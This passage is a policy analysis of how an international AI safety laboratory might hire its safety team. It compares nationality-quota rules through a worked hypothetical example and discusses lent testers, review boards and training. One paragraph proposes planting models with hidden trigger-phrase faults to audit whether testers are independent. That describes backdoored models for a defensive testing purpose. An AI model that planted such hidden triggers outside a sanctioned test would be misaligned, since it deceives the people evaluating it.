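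In July 2026 the EU also invited bids for seven "gigafactories" to train AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), and in November it planned to invest €50 billion in AI and quantum computing (CNA, *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing*, 2026). Large sites like the gigafactories may take some pressure off hiring, because governments can compete for them instead of for research posts.

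### A safety team of 100

A hypothetical laboratory illustrates how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose it has eight members, counting the EU as one, as ITER does, and needs a safety team of 100. It gets 1,000 qualified applicants, whose average ability is the same wherever they come from. The example uses the UN's real weights and CERN's real limit on interviews, but the members, their budget shares and the number of applicants from each are assumptions.

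| Member | Budget share | Applicants | Open competition | By contribution | UN formula | CERN's interview rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 400 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 35 |
| EU | 25% | 230 | 23 | 25 | 19 | 28 |
| China | 20% | 100 | 10 | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 7% | 130 | 13 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Japan | 6% | 20 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Canada | 3% | 60 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| India | 3% | 50 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
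| Kenya | 1% | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The last column doesn't add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Under the UN formula, the eight members split 40 posts equally, five each. China gets another 11 for paying 20% of the budget (20% of 55 posts) and about two for its population, for a total of 18. The example uses each member's share of the group's combined population, instead of the world's, so that the posts add up to 100.

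The formula's results depend heavily on what counts as a member. If the EU's 27 countries joined separately, the laboratory would have 34 members. Together the EU countries would get about 46 posts instead of 19, while the United States would get 21 and Kenya two, with no change in anyone's payments or applicants. Negotiators would probably argue about how to count members long before they argued about any individual appointment.

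CERN's rule applies to interviews rather than posts. At most half of the people invited may come from overrepresented countries. A new laboratory has no staff yet, so in this example a member counts as overrepresented if its nationals would win a larger share of posts in open competition than its share of the budget. That covers the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and India. The laboratory interviews 370 people, about the same number per job as CERN did in 2019.

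If CVs were a perfect guide to ability, the rule wouldn't change who was hired. The four overrepresented members could send only 185 people to interviews instead of 237, but those 185 would include all 64 who would have won posts anyway. The last column shows what would happen if CVs were only a rough guide to ability (a correlation of 0.5) and interviews then revealed it fully. The four members would lose about eight posts, of which the EU would gain five and China only two, because the EU has more applicants. A limit on overrepresented countries doesn't direct posts to the most underrepresented ones, as ITER found when it tried to hire more people from outside the EU.

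### How realistic the pool is

The number of applicants from each country matters most in the example and is the hardest input to check. There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of AI safety researchers by nationality. Counts of published papers usually go by where the author works, and they miss research that companies don't publish.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a rough idea. Most of its 33 writers worked in the United States, Europe or Canada, and only one worked in Beijing. That fits the large American and European shares in the example, but it suggests that China's 10% of applicants might be too high. But one chair picked these writers for a report in English, so they are a poor sample of the world's researchers. The report also lists their employers rather than their nationalities, and a Chinese citizen at an American university would count as Chinese under a nationality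 rule.

That last point could make balance much easier to achieve. The laboratory might meet most of its target for Chinese staff by hiring Chinese researchers who already live abroad, much as the UN's AI panel has African members who work at American universities. But a tester who left China at 18 might not reassure Beijing, and Washington might worry that the same person was too close to Beijing.

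### The cost in quality

In the selection model from the discussion of hiring quality, the 100 people hired through open competition would average an estimated 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. Allocating posts by contribution would lower this to 1.70, and the UN formula would lower it to 1.63. CERN's rule would reduce it by only about 0.01.

These average losses are small, partly because the large contributors also have many applicants, but the loss in some individual posts would be much larger. Under the UN formula, 23 of the 100 posts would go to people who would not have been hired in open competition. Six of Kenya's ten applicants would get jobs, and the sixth would probably be slightly worse than the average applicant, while the weakest person hired in open competition would be about 1.3 standard deviations better than average. In practice the laboratory would probably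 leave some of those posts empty, as the UN does when countries are below their ranges.

The team's average also falls much further if fewer Chinese people apply. Suppose China had 30 applicants instead of 100, close to its share of the Safety Report's writers, and the United States had the other 70. China would still be due 20 posts by contribution, so two thirds of its applicants would get in. The team's average would fall to 1.55 under a contribution rule and 1.50 under the UN formula. A member that pays a fifth of the budget but has few specialists would therefore lower the average more than a small member such as Kenya would.

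None of these rules would exclude the very best researchers if the 100 posts were interchangeable. The UN formula leaves room for 25 Americans, so it would exclude only those ranked 26th or lower among Americans. It would do real damage if the laboratory applied it separately to each speciality. A group of eight people studying one technique would have room for two Americans, so if five of the world's eight best people at that technique were American, the group would lose three of them.

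### Research posts

Jobs on a safety team differ in how much they depend on rare skill and on trust. Some staff would research how to make models behave as intended. Others would test finished models and advise on whether to release them.

For research posts, the case against a geographic balance rule is strong. Only a few people may be able to find out why a model behaves as it does, or design training that makes it more reliable, and one of them may be worth more than several good colleagues. Other researchers can also check the results. If a Canadian invents a way to stop a model from misleading its users, researchers in Beijing can test whether it works on their own models, so they don't need to trust the inventor.

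Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least 25% of their laboratory's computing and staff spending for basic research, such as work on understanding and limiting what models do. That would protect the research from more commercial programmes, but it could make recruitment harder, because the laboratory would have to fill many of its most specialized posts at once. A nationality quota would then leave it with very little choice of candidates.

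There are still decent arguments for mixing nationalities among researchers. Whether a model behaves as intended depends on whose intentions are used, and researchers from one country may not notice that it gives bad advice in Hindi or misunderstands what a Kenyan user finds offensive. The laboratory can deal with much of this by hiring people who speak the relevant languages for those tests. Nationality is a poor guide to who speaks them, since many Indians, for example, don't speak Hindi.

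A better argument for quotas is that the usual recruiters may overlook good people, especially since safety research developed in a few places. But the laboratory could find these people without reserving posts, by advertising widely and interviewing more candidates.

### Assurance posts

Trust matters much more when the team advises on whether to release a model. Suppose a release in the example needs two thirds of the votes, weighted by contribution. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom together have 67%, so they could release a model over China's objections. But if China didn't believe the safety tests, it might stop paying or start a competing project. That would be especially dangerous under a plan like MAGIC, where members have agreed not to develop advanced AI anywhere else.

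If a model helps testers break into a secure network, they can prove it to any member by showing the record and letting others repeat the test. Proving that a model can't do something is much harder, since testers who find no danger may not have looked hard enough. The people who read the result have to judge how skilled and honest the testers were. Approvals usually rest on findings of no danger, so trust in the testers matters more when a model passes its tests than when it fails.

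Mixing nationalities can help a safety team. China would find it harder to dismiss a model's approval as American if Chinese testers had looked for dangers and found none. UNMOVIC made the same argument for its mixed inspection teams in Iraq. Testers from different countries may also look for different dangers. An American might think first about how the model could be used to attack American power stations, and a Chinese colleague about attacks on Chinese ones.

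Skill matters just as much, though, and a weak team that everybody trusts could be worse than a good team that some members doubt. Members who doubt a team may insist on more tests and find its mistakes, but nobody has any reason to look again when a trusted team misses a danger. This is the best reason not to fill assurance posts by formula, even though balance is more useful there than in research.

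Nationality may also be the wrong thing to balance. Critics of the UN's AI panel have worried more about its members' ties to companies than about their nationalities. French and Indian safety testers who both hope to work for the same American company next year may be less independent than two Americans with no such plans.

### Whether lent staff could judge a model

A joint laboratory would be tempted to borrow its testers from governments and AI companies, which already employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models. It would need testers at once, and borrowing staff let UNSCOM start work in Iraq within two months.

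Petropoulos and colleagues would let a company fund a programme that interested it, contribute staff or data, and receive part of the rights to any resulting inventions. The laboratory would also license some of its models to companies. Suppose an engineer on loan from one of them tests a model that their employer hopes to sell. If the engineer objects, they return in a year to a manager whose product they delayed. Most engineers would probably still try to be honest, but they might stop looking for problems a little sooner.

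Government employees on loan would have a similar problem, but some governments might want a model released quickly because they had paid for it, while others might want it delayed because they feared a rival would benefit more. The employees would know which result their own government preferred without being told.

Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* criticizes the Commission's plans for differing from CERN, which takes only public money so that private interests can't influence its decisions. Relying only on public money isn't realistic for EFAI, given how much its private partners have promised. But a laboratory with private funding could still pay for its assurance posts entirely from its members' assessed contributions. Companies could then fund research and chips without paying the people who decide whether a model is safe.

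A joint laboratory could copy ITER's rule that keeps lent staff out of posts in safety, security and executive management. Lent staff could still build tests, maintain equipment and explain how a model works, but a direct employee would run the final tests and sign the advice on release. The rule wouldn't remove every conflict of interest, because direct employees may also have promised to return to a government job, as ITER's Indian staff have. The laboratory would need to ask about such promises when hiring.

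The laboratory could also measure whether lent testers were independent. It could train harmless models with hidden faults, such as one that gives wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears, and mix them in with the real ones. If employees found 18 of 20 faults and lent testers found 12, the lent testers would need more training. If the lent testers missed faults mainly in models they thought came from their own company or country, bias would be a better explanation. A test with 20 faults could reveal only a large difference. Testers who guessed which models were planted might also work harder on those.

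Borrowing testers would make most sense in the first year or two, before the laboratory had hired its own. The arrangement would need a firm end date. UNSCOM's backers expected its work to take about a year, but it was still relying on lent inspectors more than seven years later, when the inspectors left Iraq.

### Free hiring with a balanced review board

A joint laboratory could ignore nationality when hiring its safety team and balance nationalities on a separate board that reviews the team's work. Similarly, the chair of the International AI Safety Report chooses its writers for their expertise, and governments nominate reviewers. In the invented laboratory, the team would keep its average of 1.75, and each of the eight members could have a seat on the board.

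Petropoulos and colleagues propose a Scaling and Deployment Board that could play this part. It would consist of independent experts who don't answer to the Executive Director. It would advise on whether to scale up and release models, and audit how well the laboratory followed its own safety rules. They set no nationality rule for the board, but representatives of the member states would appoint it and would probably want a mixture of nationalities.

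Reviewers depend on the team they are reviewing. The Safety Report's reviewers can look up the published studies it cites, but only people inside the laboratory could examine an unreleased model. A report on a weak test that found nothing might look much like a report on a good test. The board could avoid this dependence if it had its own access to the models and enough money to repeat a few important tests. It would then need skilled testers whom every member trusted, which is the original recruitment problem again, though for perhaps ten people instead of 100.

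### Balance across the whole laboratory

Governments could also set nationality targets for the laboratory as a whole and let each team hire without its own quota. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has 2,000 staff, of whom about 494 would be American under the UN formula. If its 100-person safety team hired openly and had 40 Americans, the other 1,900 posts would need 454 Americans, a small change in their share from 24.7% to 23.9%.

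Balancing nationalities across the whole laboratory, but not within each team, is probably the easiest way to satisfy governments that mainly want a fair number of jobs. It does less for those that want influence or information. China could have 356 staff, well above the number it has at most international bodies, and still have nobody present when the safety team discussed a dangerous model. India has this problem at ITER, where it has many people on loan but few in posts with much authority. A laboratory could answer the complaint by publishing nationality figures by grade and team, but governments would soon use them to demand balance within the teams too.

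### Exemptions for specialists

A milder balance rule would exempt the safety team's posts that need the rarest skills. If 40 of the 100 posts were exempt research posts, the UN formula would apply to the other 60. Assuming both groups of posts drew similar mixes of applicants, the team's average quality would be about 1.68, compared with 1.63 if the formula applied to all 100. About 14 posts, instead of 23, would go to people who would not have been hired in open competition.

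Managers would have a strong incentive to stretch the exemption. Almost any safety post can sound unique if its job description is specific enough, and a manager who already had a candidate in mind could write one to fit. CERN asks directors to approve its list of exempt jobs, but directors also want good staff. A fixed limit, such as 40 posts, would stop the list from growing, but it would force managers to choose between protecting an outstanding tester and an outstanding researcher, and it would be out of date as soon as the work changed.

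### Mixed test teams

The laboratory could hire testers through open competition and then mix nationalities when assigning them to tests. If it hired 60 testers this way, for 15 teams of four, about 24 would be American and six Chinese. Six Chinese testers couldn't cover all 15 teams, but they would be enough if the laboratory needed mixed teams only for the tests used to decide whether to release a model.

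This gets most of the trust that balance can offer, without changing who gets hired. It also helps the laboratory replace a tester if a member objects to them, as the IAEA does with inspectors. Security vetting could still keep some members' citizens away from the most dangerous tests, whatever the laboratory's rules on balance.

People on a mixed team may feel that they represent their countries, particularly if everyone knows that they were chosen for their nationality. When they disagree, they may settle on a vague statement that everyone can sign, such as "some concerns remain". That would be little use to a board that had to decide the next day whether to release a model. The laboratory could ask each tester to write down a separate estimate of the danger before the team met, and then show the board all the estimates. The board would see the disagreement, but governments could also see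 which of their nationals had given an inconvenient answer. Removing the names would help only a little if a team had just one Chinese member.

### Paid training for underrepresented members

The laboratory could also pay to train people from members that had too few specialists. If training in the example raised the number of qualified Japanese applicants from 20 to 60 and the number of Kenyans from 10 to 40, Japan would still get eight posts and Kenya six under the UN formula, but each country could choose from a much larger group. The team's average would rise from 1.63 to 1.74, almost as high as in the original open competition.

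Those 70 extra applicants needn't cost much. At an assumed €100,000 a year each, two years would cost €14 million, while the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI*, the first report from the think tank behind the European blueprint, called for a budget of €30–35 billion over three years. Companies might also help. In October 2026 the European Commission launched RAISE, a scheme that invites companies and foundations to support the use of AI in science. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists training and access to advanced models among the things they can offer. Nvidia and Google DeepMind were among the first to make commitments. A laboratory that used such help for its testers would have to make sure they didn't learn entirely from the companies whose models they might later judge.

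Training probably brings the most benefit for its cost, but it is slow and the laboratory can't control what trainees do afterwards. People who can test advanced models can also earn high salaries at AI companies, so a Kenyan trainee might go to London instead of joining the team. The laboratory could require trainees to work for it for a few years, although that might deter the best candidates, who have the most other options. If training takes two years, it also won't produce staff in time to judge the laboratory's first models. EFAI is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027, so even people who began training on its first day wouldn't finish until 2029.
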